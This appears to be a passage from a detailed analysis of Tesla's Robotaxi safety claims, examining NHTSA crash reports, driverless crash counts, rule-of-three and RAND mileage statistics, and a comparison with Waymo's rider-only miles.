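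Whether remote help makes a mile supervised depends on what the operator does. An operator who responds only after a car has stopped and requested help cannot prevent a crash during the rest of the trip. One who continuously watches a single car's video feed, ready to brake, would be a remote safety monitor. Which of these is closer to Tesla's practice depends on how many cars each operator covers and how often operators step in, and Tesla has disclosed neither number.

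## Crash reports and the claim of "zero notable incidents"

On the July 22, 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy told investors there had been "zero notable incidents over 380,000 miles". He added that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Fox Business quotes both statements. The first claim is hard to disprove because "notable" is undefined, so Tesla could call almost any crash too minor to count. The remark about stationary cars is easier to check because federal rules require Tesla to report certain crashes, and the government publishes the reports.

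### Which crashes Tesla must report

NHTSA collects the reports under its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, including Tesla. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the rules that took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any time within 30 seconds of the impact and at least one of the following happened:

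- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed a tow
- the property damage passed a set threshold

Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly.

Tesla files Robotaxi crashes under these rules even when a monitor is aboard. The rules are looser for driver-assistance systems such as FSD (Supervised), where a tow or property damage alone does not make a crash reportable. If an owner's car scrapes a post with FSD on, the federal data will not include the crash, but Tesla may have to report a Robotaxi crash that does the same damage.

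NHTSA releases the data about once a month. The data include the month of each crash but not the day, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The companies write the reports and must file them before they have confirmed every detail, so the first version can be wrong. Tesla initially reported that an airbag had deployed and the car had needed a tow in an Austin crash in September 2025, but later corrected both entries.

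The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. For June 2026, Waymo filed 46 monthly reports and Tesla filed two, but Waymo had nearly 3,900 cars, so these counts alone can't show whose cars crash more often per mile. Calculating a crash rate for Robotaxi requires dividing the federal count by the mileage Tesla reports. The reports also leave out near misses, traffic violations and cars that get stuck without hitting anything.

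The counts are complete only if Tesla reports on time. Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, and NHTSA (2025) opened an audit. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That October, NHTSA sent the company a formal request, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The audit concerns Tesla's reporting under the order in general, but if Robotaxi reports also arrive late, the totals for recent months will rise.

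### The 17 crashes with a monitor aboard

Electrek's article on the million miles disputed the July claim by citing at least 17 incidents in government documents as of May. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, all 17 happened between July 2025 and March 2026 with a safety monitor in the car, so they don't contradict a claim about unsupervised miles.

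The crash reports show what kinds of collisions the cars have. Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold the narrative of every report, arguing that publication would cause it financial harm. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the narratives included.

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the 17 crashes by who made contact. In eight, another road user hit the Tesla. For example, a truck rear-ended one at a stop sign, and a turning city bus scraped another with its bicycle rack. In seven, the Tesla made contact while the software was driving. One car backed into a wooden utility pole at 1 mile an hour, one clipped a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, and one hit a metal chain at a parking lot entrance. A dog ran into an intersection, collided with a car going 27 miles an hour, and ran away. Remote operators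 were driving in the remaining two crashes.

Electrek concluded from the narratives that the software was not to blame for most of the crashes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis*, judged Tesla at fault in 12 of the 22 crashes on file by July. Much of this disagreement comes from how they treat crashes caused by remote operators, which are Tesla's fault but not the software's. By Alvarez's count, the car hit something while the software was driving in seven of the 17 crashes, and the total rises to nine when Tesla's staff are included. Fault is also hard to assign in the crash involving the dog and in one where the car struck a curb after a tire was punctured.

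Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries, both in July 2025. In one, the remote operator drove a Tesla into a metal fence. In the other, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was creeping forward at 2 miles an hour in a turn lane, and the monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. Electrek said the second crash was technically the SUV driver's fault, but asked whether overly cautious driving makes such collisions more likely.

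### Driverless crashes before the July claim

By July 20, two days before the earnings call, Electrek counted 22 Robotaxi crashes on file. These included the 17, four from May and June, and one other, probably a crash described by Asianet Newsable in which another driver hit a stopped Tesla with only a monitor inside. Two more June crashes became public in August. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes both.

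That makes six crashes in May and June without a monitor. Unlike its narratives for the earlier crashes, Tesla's narratives for these six don't mention a monitor. The total also matches the monthly counts of driverless crashes that Motorhead published in November.

| Month in 2026 | City | What happened | Was the Tesla moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Dallas | The Tesla hit a thin metal chain across a parking lot entrance | Yes, at 5 mph |
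| May | Houston | A remote operator hit a tree stump | Yes, at 2 mph |
| May | Austin | A construction truck reversed into the Tesla | No |
| June | Austin | An SUV reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot | No, according to the narrative |
| June | Austin | An SUV changing lanes hit another car, then the Tesla at a red light | No |
| June | Dallas | A parked car reversed into the Tesla in an alley | No |

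Four of the six crashes fit Elluswamy's description of other drivers hitting a stationary Tesla, although for one of them Tesla listed the car's movement as "Backing", which contradicts its written account of the crash. In the other two crashes, a moving Tesla hit a fixed object.

Tesla's filing on the Dallas crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15399* (2026), lists the driver as "None" and the automated system as engaged. Tesla therefore can't argue, as it could for the Houston crash, that the crash doesn't count against the software because a remote operator was driving. Tesla submitted the filing in June, a month before the call, so Elluswamy's remark about stationary cars was wrong.

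He applied the claim to all 380,000 miles, which include miles driven in May. He may have been thinking only of the latest filings, since Tesla's two monthly reports for June both describe other drivers hitting a stationary car.

Three more driverless crashes happened in July. NHTSA publishes only the month of each crash, so it is unclear how many came before the call.

### Fault and severity

Two of the May crashes look almost the same in the data. The Dallas crash involved the chain, and the Austin crash, covered in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400* (2026), involved the construction truck. Both happened in the early afternoon and involved an empty Model Y with the automated system engaged. Tesla filed both as monthly reports of property damage, with no injuries, no airbag deployment and no tow.

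According to the narratives, however, another driver clearly caused the Austin collision, which wasn't the case in Dallas. In Dallas, the Tesla turned into the entrance and drove into the chain. In Austin, the Tesla was following the truck through a street narrowed by parked cars when the truck stopped abruptly and then reversed into it. Tesla's short account of its own crash can't settle whether a careful driver would have waited for the truck to clear the narrow stretch.

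A crash can also be more severe without being Tesla's fault. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15342* covers a June crash that an SUV driver caused by reversing into a stopped Robotaxi with a passenger aboard. Electrek notes that the Robotaxi needed a tow and that Tesla filed a five-day report. This crash was more serious than the Dallas crash by the order's criteria.

Whether the July claim is true depends on what "notable" means. If it means "reportable", the claim is false, because Tesla had at least six reportable driverless crashes in May and June alone. If it means "caused by Tesla", the claim is also false, because of the crashes involving the chain and the tree stump. If it means "causing an injury", the record supports the claim, since none of the six reports lists one. The three July crashes probably don't change this, because Motorhead counts only one driverless injury crash through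 September, and it appears to be a September crash in Dallas.

Elluswamy could therefore defensibly say that the driverless cars' crashes involved no reported injuries and that other drivers caused most of the crashes. That is a good record, though 380,000 miles is a short distance in which to expect a serious crash.

### Driverless crashes from July to September

Motorhead's November count lists 43 Robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The count ends in September because federal data lags behind the crashes by a month or more.

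Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on September 3. Those miles included 18 reported crashes through the end of August, plus any from the first three days of September.

Remote operators caused two of the nine August crashes. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y in Dallas that was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. An operator took control and touched the SUV at 0.4 miles an hour. In an Austin alley, another operator hit a dumpster at about 1 mile an hour. Neither car had a passenger. Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but takeovers that ended safely would generally not appear in crash reports.

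The driverless crash with the most serious reported injury involved no other vehicle. In September, a Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole near a Dallas work zone at about 29 miles an hour. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, one rider alleged that they had sought medical care, and Tesla filed the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization. The classification seems to be based on what the rider told the company.

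*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight Cybercab crashes on record by mid-November. Four were driverless and happened in Austin. The other four involved cars with a steering wheel and pedals under human supervision, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. One of these was a collision with a passenger car at 53 miles an hour in Florida, for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. Motorhead's count of 43 crashes probably leaves out most of the supervised Cybercab crashes, because 17 of its 19 crashes with a monitor had happened by March, so it can include at most two of the four.

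It is less clear whether anyone was hurt in a driverless Cybercab. Loynds mentions a hospital visit after an Austin crash at 5 miles an hour but doesn't say whether a human was supervising. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, both Cybercab injury crashes happened during high-speed runs with a test driver, and the driverless cars were going no faster than about 5 miles an hour. Motorhead's count supports Webtekno's account that neither injury crash was driverless. It includes only one driverless crash with a hospital visit, the one caused by the Dallas pothole.

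Motorhead also argues that crashes have been rising faster than mileage. They did from July to August, when driverless crashes tripled and mileage roughly doubled, but over a longer period the crash rate has fallen. Tesla's driverless cars had six reported crashes in the 220,000 to 250,000 miles they had driven by the end of June, or about one every 40,000 miles. From July to September they had 18 in about 1.7 million miles, or about one every 95,000. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Late reports could still raise the September count, but it would take about 25 more crashes to bring the third-quarter rate up to the earlier level.

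### Federal investigations

No federal defect investigation into crashes by driverless Robotaxis appears in the published files or coverage. NHTSA opened an audit on launch day, but the audit file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), concerns the car's equipment and design.

NHTSA uses crash reports to open investigations. In May 2026 it used them to open one into Avride, another robotaxi company, with an estimated 200 vehicles. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects in the road. NHTSA has not opened a similar case against Tesla, but this is weak evidence in Tesla's favor. Tesla's driverless cars had only just begun to appear in the data that month, and the collisions they caused in the following months were mostly too slow to do much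 harm.

A car that speeds past a school without crashing breaks the law, but the Standing General Order doesn't require a report. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition includes three links to video footage, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. On October 9 the agency began evaluating whether to grant the petition.

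### Whether the record shows that cameras are enough

Elluswamy used the first 380,000 miles to defend Tesla's choice of sensors as well as its safety record. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Elluswamy told investors that "so-called experts" had always claimed that safe driving requires lidar, radar and high-definition maps, and that Tesla's record showed otherwise: "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras."

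To refute the claim that safe driving requires lidar, Tesla would have to show that its fleet is safe without it, including in the conditions where lidar would help most. At higher speeds, a car has to detect obstacles from farther away, and in July Electrek noted that Robotaxis did not yet use higher-speed routes without someone in the car. Darkness is also harder for cameras than for lidar, which supplies its own light. Tesla at first stopped running its driverless Cybercabs in Austin at 11 p.m., but has since lifted the restriction. Loynds finds the curfew understandable given the poorer visibility, though Tesla may have had other reasons.

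In the minor crashes, Robotaxis twice hit a metal chain at a parking lot entrance, in Austin in September 2025 and in Dallas eight months later. Others hit a pole, a trailer hitch and the side of a parked tow truck. Electrek suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped in the crashes with a monitor aboard. That's plausible, since these sensors measure the distance to nearby objects directly. But Tesla's narratives don't make clear whether the cameras failed to pick up the chain or the software detected it and misjudged the gap, and additional sensors might not have fixed a planning mistake.

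Elluswamy's argument has the same weakness. The cars' good injury record could be due to the cameras, but also to low speeds, small service areas or help from remote operators. A better test would be to replay Tesla's collisions and near misses with lidar data added and count how many the car would have avoided. Neither Elluswamy nor Electrek offers such a comparison.

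## What a million miles can show statistically

A fleet that drives a million miles without a serious crash may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. Estimating how often ordinary drivers would have the same record over the same distance helps show which is more likely. A million miles is just long enough for this comparison to be informative about injury crashes, but a comparison of deaths would need about 250 million miles.

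### The rule of three

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. If a certain kind of crash happens at a rate of λ per mile, a fleet that drives n miles should expect λn of them. The probability of having exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

and the probability of having none is e^(−λn). If the true rate is two per million miles, for example, a fleet still has a 13.5% chance of driving a million miles without a single crash.

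A clean record can't show that the rate is zero, but it makes high rates unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has been harmed yet.

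With no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 7.9 per million miles after 380,000 miles and 3.0 after a million. One event in a million miles raises the bound to 4.7, the solution of e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05, and a second raises it to 6.3. A fleet with one event needs about 58% more miles than a fleet with none to reach the same bound, but its earlier miles still count. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, an anonymous analysis of the July claim, therefore overstates the effect when it says that one incident "resets the clock".

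The 5% threshold is a convention, and some analysts split it between the two ends of an interval. For a million miles with no crashes, this raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 3.0 to 3.7 per million miles. If the human crash rate is between those figures, the choice determines whether the miles are enough to conclude that Robotaxis crash less often than human drivers.

### How often human drivers crash

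NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 rates were slightly higher in the two states where Tesla runs driverless cars, at 1.21 in Texas and 1.24 in Florida. The newest national rate, 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, comes from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), but first quarters usually have lower rates than the rest of the year.

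For less severe crashes on city streets, the best published rates come from two studies of Waymo, both of which leave out freeways. Waymo publishes human benchmarks for the places where its taxis operate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calculated human rates from police records. The two human injury rates for Austin differ by more than a factor of two, mainly because Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

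The table shows the expected results for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers. The last column gives the distance the fleet would have to drive without an event to bring the 95% upper bound on its event rate down to the human rate.

| Kind of event | Human rate per million miles | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Chance of none in 1 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
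| Death (Texas, NHTSA) | 0.012 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 248 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (Austin, Waymo) | 0.17 | 94% | 84% | 17.6 million |
| Injury crash in police records (Austin, Teoh and colleagues) | 1.42 | 58% | 24% | 2.1 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle (Austin, Waymo) | 2.32 | 41% | 10% | 1.3 million |
| Injury crash, including unreported ones (Austin, Waymo) | 3.25 | 29% | 3.9% | 920,000 |

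The death rate counts people killed, while the other rates count vehicles involved in crashes. Counting vehicles suits a comparison with a taxi fleet because the company reports every crash involving one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues collected data showing that 4,895 vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Even at that higher rate, a fleet would have a 97.8% chance of driving a million miles without a fatal crash.

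A million miles without a death is almost no evidence of safety. A fleet ten times as deadly as Texas drivers would still have an 89% chance of going that far without one.

### What a clean injury record would mean

Injury crashes are common enough for a million miles to be informative. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for its five areas combined. A fleet that was just as safe would have a 22% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, but only a 1.8% chance of driving a million. Having no injury crashes would have been unremarkable in July, but by September it would have been good evidence that the cars were safer than that benchmark.

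One injury crash in the first million miles would not show that Tesla's cars were worse than human drivers, or even that they were no better. A fleet twice as safe as those drivers would still average two injury crashes in a million miles and would have none only 13.5% of the time.

These calculations require a documented count of injury crashes, which the claim of "zero notable incidents" does not provide. Zero can be used in the formula only if every injury crash would have counted as notable. If Tesla left out crashes that other drivers caused, for example, the human benchmark would have to exclude them too. If other drivers cause half of the four injury crashes per million miles, the benchmark would fall to two, and the chance of no counted crashes in a million miles at the human rate would rise from 1.8% to 13.5%.

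The federal crash reports are a better source. The only driverless injury crash through September in Motorhead's count of them is apparently the one at the Dallas pothole. If it happened after September 3, the first million miles had no reported injury crash, and the upper bound of 3.0 is just below Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25. If it happened in the first days of September, before the announcement, the bound is 4.7 and the comparison is inconclusive.

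Later driving makes that date less important. One injury crash in the nearly two million miles driven by the end of September gives an upper bound of about 2.4 per million miles. That is clearly below Waymo's benchmark for Austin but well above the 1.42 that Teoh and colleagues derived from police records. Whether the data show that Tesla's cars injure people less often than human drivers do therefore depends on which benchmark is appropriate. Waymo's is probably too high, because it reflects the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, while Tesla's service was often limited to outlying areas. The police figure is probably too low, because Tesla must report any alleged injury, even one that a human driver might never report to the police.

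Minor crashes happen more often, so their rate is easier to measure. Tesla reported 18 driverless crashes through the end of August, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 28 per million miles. But no crash rate for human drivers covers the same kind of crash. Teoh and colleagues read 736 reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person might have called the police about only 22% of them. That share is probably higher under the current federal rules, which no longer require reports of the slightest contacts. Without knowing how much higher, one can't compare Tesla's 18 crashes with the 3.48 per million miles that police record for human drivers in Austin.

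### *Driving to Safety*

The best-known study of the mileage problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND. It calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety under three increasingly demanding tests.

The easiest test assumes that the cars have no failures. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence level, the required distance is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three approximates this formula and gives the same figure, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

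Estimating the death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

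A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. Driving that far without a death is often quoted as the way to prove a fleet is as safe as human drivers, but a fleet has to be several times safer than they are to be likely to do it.

The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It later rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. The first test requires 248 million miles without a death if the benchmark is the Texas rate for 2025, or about 303 million if it is the national rate for early 2026. Tesla's first million miles were less than half a percent of either distance.

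Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has long made the same point about the industry's mileage claims. In slides for San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) listed "We have 5 MILLION miles of testing" among the industry's overstated claims and replied that proving the vehicles save lives takes more than 100 million miles. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo grew much faster than he assumed and had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers even that distance too short.

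### Objections to the RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* assumes a fleet of 100 cars when it converts miles into years. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, called the 400 years needed for 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Tesla's growth supports his point. At the 101,000 miles a week Tesla averaged last summer, 248 million miles would take 47 years. At roughly 1.7 million miles a week, its probable pace in early December if all its "autonomous" miles were unsupervised, the same distance would take less than three years.

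A larger fleet can drive the needed miles sooner, but it doesn't reduce how many are needed. It also exposes the public to the risk before anyone has measured it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many automated vehicles were on the roads.

A second objection is that less severe crashes provide evidence earlier than deaths do. Kalra and Paddock's figures support this. Using national rates for all roads, they calculated that 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to assess injuries and 1.6 million to assess reported crashes. CleanTechnica (2025) argued that Waymo's data at 96 million miles gave a real early signal on serious injuries, although the distance was too short to judge deaths. It credited Waymo with publishing the clear mileage total and defined set of comparable outcomes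 needed for such a comparison. Tesla's September announcement gave only a mileage total.

This approach works only if the rates of minor and severe crashes rise and fall together. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death. If the same ratio held for software, a fleet with few injury crashes would also have few deaths, but software can fail in different ways than people do. Koopman's 2023 slides describe human drivers as imperfect but good at avoiding the worst crashes, and computers as lacking common sense. A car that almost never rear-ends anyone but occasionally fails to recognize a pedestrian lying in the road could have fewer injury crashes but more deaths than a human driver.

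Injury counts are also a weak measure for driverless taxis because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Airbag deployments are less affected, since Waymo says its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. According to the table, a fleet would need about 1.3 million miles without an airbag deployment to match human drivers in Austin, so Tesla could have passed that test within weeks of the announcement.

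A more fundamental objection is that nobody judges a car on its mileage alone. In the same mailing-list thread, Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but proposed the more realistic question of how much the driving should add to the confidence people already had. The many precautions engineers take before they put a car on the road also count as evidence. This is a Bayesian approach, which starts with a range of plausible crash rates, called a *prior*, and revises it as miles accumulate.

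Under this method, a million miles can be strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. Suppose someone expects four injury crashes per million miles and considers lower rates likelier than higher ones, following an exponential distribution. A million miles without an injury crash would cut the expected rate to 0.8. If they also start with an expected rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a million miles without a death would lower that rate by about 1%. Strigini and Bev Littlewood similarly concluded in 1993 that the flying done before a commercial aircraft was certified added almost nothing to the case for an accident rate of one in a billion hours.

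Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all available information when no event has occurred. They warn that a deliberately cautious prior can lead to bad decisions. For Robotaxi, that information would include Tesla's simulations and its tests with monitors aboard. But outsiders can use only what Tesla publishes, so a skeptic and an enthusiast can start from very different priors and still disagree after the first million miles.

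### Whether the miles are comparable

The calculations so far assume that the car and its driving conditions stayed the same throughout the million miles, which they did not. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists this as a main limit of the RAND method, because every software update, and every change in where and how the cars drive, could invalidate earlier experience.

Tesla was using an early version 15 of its driving software in July 2026. Counting only the 620,000 miles driven from July 22 on would raise the upper bound for a clean record from 3.0 to 4.8 per million miles. Counting only the miles driven after about August 3, which are half the total, would raise it to 6.0. A company that updates its software every few weeks might never drive far enough on a single version to show much statistically.

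Waymo defends pooling miles from different versions because recent driving makes up most of a growing fleet's total, and because dividing the miles into smaller groups makes real differences harder to detect. Researchers have also long grouped several manufacturers' systems together when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling miles is a reasonable way to measure how a fleet has performed so far, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how the next version will perform, because an update can introduce a defect that no earlier version had. Koopman says his 20-year estimate for Waymo assumes that this never happens, an assumption he calls wildly favorable.

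Strigini accepts that conditions change but still finds the simple calculation useful as a best case. If a million identical miles would be too few to support a claim, a million varied ones are unlikely to be enough. A million miles is therefore too few to support a claim about deaths. Whether it is enough to support one about injuries remains open, because even the best case favors Tesla only slightly.

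The cities also differ, and Tesla did not break the million miles down by city. If one city accounted for 50,000 of those miles with no injury crashes, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles. That is far too high to show that the cars are safe in local traffic, so any claim that they are safe in a new city assumes the software drives there as well as it does in Austin.

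Nearly all of the miles come from Model Ys, so even a clean record can't rule out problems specific to the Cybercab. The miles are relevant to the Cybercab only to the extent that the two cars share software. The Cybercab is a two-seater with different dimensions, so it may detect objects, brake and steer differently, and its occupants may fare differently in the same collision.

Tesla also chooses where and when its cars drive, which affects how many crashes to expect. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet as safe as local drivers would have a 14% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash in Phoenix, but only about a 0.1% chance in San Francisco. Waymo does not publish benchmarks for Dallas, Houston or the Florida cities. Even within a city, crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas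 and late at night. If Tesla keeps its cars out of heavy rain or off difficult streets, its record should be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets in the same weather.

Shared software also undermines the assumption that crashes are independent. A flaw in Tesla's software is present in every car that runs it, so the same situation can make one car after another crash, as may have happened in the two collisions with metal chains. If crashes cluster, their number varies more than the Poisson model assumes, and the bounds understate the uncertainty. Jones, who disputed the RAND fleet size, also has reservations about applying Poisson models to software failures.

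### What safety researchers make of mileage

Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons with human drivers, for example by counting only crashes that were mostly their own cars' fault or by comparing easy driving with an average that includes dangerous driving. The summary of the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), released four weeks after Tesla's announcement, also raises the role of remote operators and the danger to other road users when a robotaxi stops or brakes without reason. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits another car, the company's crash count may never include that crash.

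These criticisms apply to Waymo too, and researchers disagree about how much its far larger record shows. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Five months later, Teoh and colleagues concluded that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in the same areas, but cautioned that their results may not apply to other companies. Koopman, who considers Waymo's claims overstated, agrees that even if they are true, they are not evidence about any other company's cars. Tesla therefore needs data from its own miles to show that its cars are safe.

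Even a well-measured crash rate would not be enough under Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, which treats a lower overall rate of severe harm as a starting point and adds other tests, such as whether the cars block fire trucks. A fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers on average and still endanger one group more, such as children near schools. A mileage total, whether one million or a hundred million, would not show this unless the company also published who was hurt and where.

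## TechRadar's comparison with Waymo's 200 million miles

The day after the Cybercab launch, Leon Poultney of TechRadar compared Tesla's million miles with Waymo's record. He wrote that Tesla was growing fast enough to catch up "in theory" but was still far behind Waymo, which had passed 200 million rider-only miles and served 14 cities. He granted Tesla one advantage, which is that it designs and builds the Cybercab itself and so controls both the car and the software, while Waymo has to fit its system to vehicles from manufacturers such as Zeekr. That did not seem to be slowing Waymo, which had just added three cities.

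Poultney was right that Waymo was far ahead, but his figure for Waymo was about six months old. Waymo had probably driven more than 300 million miles by the time of the launch.

### Waymo's total on September 3

Waymo updates its rider-only total once a quarter, and each update appears nearly three months after the last mile it counts.

| Rider-only miles | Counted through | Made public |
|---|---|---|
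| 1 million | January 2023 | February 2023 |
| 100 million | July 2025 | July 15, 2025 |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | By March 20, 2026 |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | June 24, 2026 |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | September 24, 2026 |
| Over 300 million | Not stated | Late October 2026 |

The December figure comes from Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, and the March and June figures come from Waymo's safety pages. Together they imply that Waymo passed 200 million miles in the second half of February 2026. The newest total available to Poultney was 220.6 million, but he wrote only that Waymo had passed 200 million. That was true, and Waymo used the same round number in a blog post a week before the launch. Still, it is easy to mistake for a current total. Kothari used it again in December, when it was more than nine months old.

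Waymo's total grew by 50.7 million miles between March and June, or 3.9 million a week. In June, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the total would have risen from 271.3 million at the end of June to 300 million around August 20 and about 308 million on September 3.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late October that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), but Waymo had already passed that mark by the end of September. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's ride-hailing regulator showing that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September. Those miles would bring its total to about 305 million by the end of September even if its cars had driven nowhere else in that period. Had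 Waymo only just reached 300 million in late October, it would have slowed to less than half its earlier pace.

By September 3, Waymo had driven about 308 times as many unsupervised miles as Tesla, a lead of about 307 million miles. Using 200 million as Waymo's total understates that lead by about a third.

### Where Waymo drove its miles

Poultney cites Waymo's miles alongside its 14 cities, but the two figures describe different parts of Waymo's business. The 271.3 million miles come from only five metropolitan areas: 92.1 million from Phoenix, 82.4 million from the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million from Los Angeles, 21.1 million from Austin and 8.6 million from Atlanta. Waymo leaves its newer cities out of the safety analysis, so its full total is somewhat higher.

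The count of 14 comes from Waymo, as of the day it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, dates those openings to September 1 and counts 13 metropolitan areas, probably because he groups the cities differently. Waymo had reached 15 by October 30 and planned to add 15 more American cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

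Austin allows a more direct comparison, because both companies run driverless cars there and it is Tesla's largest market. Even if Tesla had driven its entire million miles in Austin, Waymo's 21.1 million by June would have been 21 times as many, a large lead but far smaller than 308 to 1. Tesla may be closer still in Dallas and Houston, where Waymo didn't carry its first riders until February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. Waymo hasn't published its mileage for either city.

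### Whether the units match

TechRadar describes rider-only miles as autonomous miles in cities where Waymo runs its ride-hailing service, as opposed to a mixture of autonomous driving and human-supervised testing. Waymo's own definition is similar, counting miles driven "without a human driver" in those cities. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a research paper by Waymo staff Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, defines the term more strictly, with no human driver in the vehicle or operating it remotely. TechRadar doesn't mention remote drivers, and this omission matters for a comparison with Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive its cars remotely.

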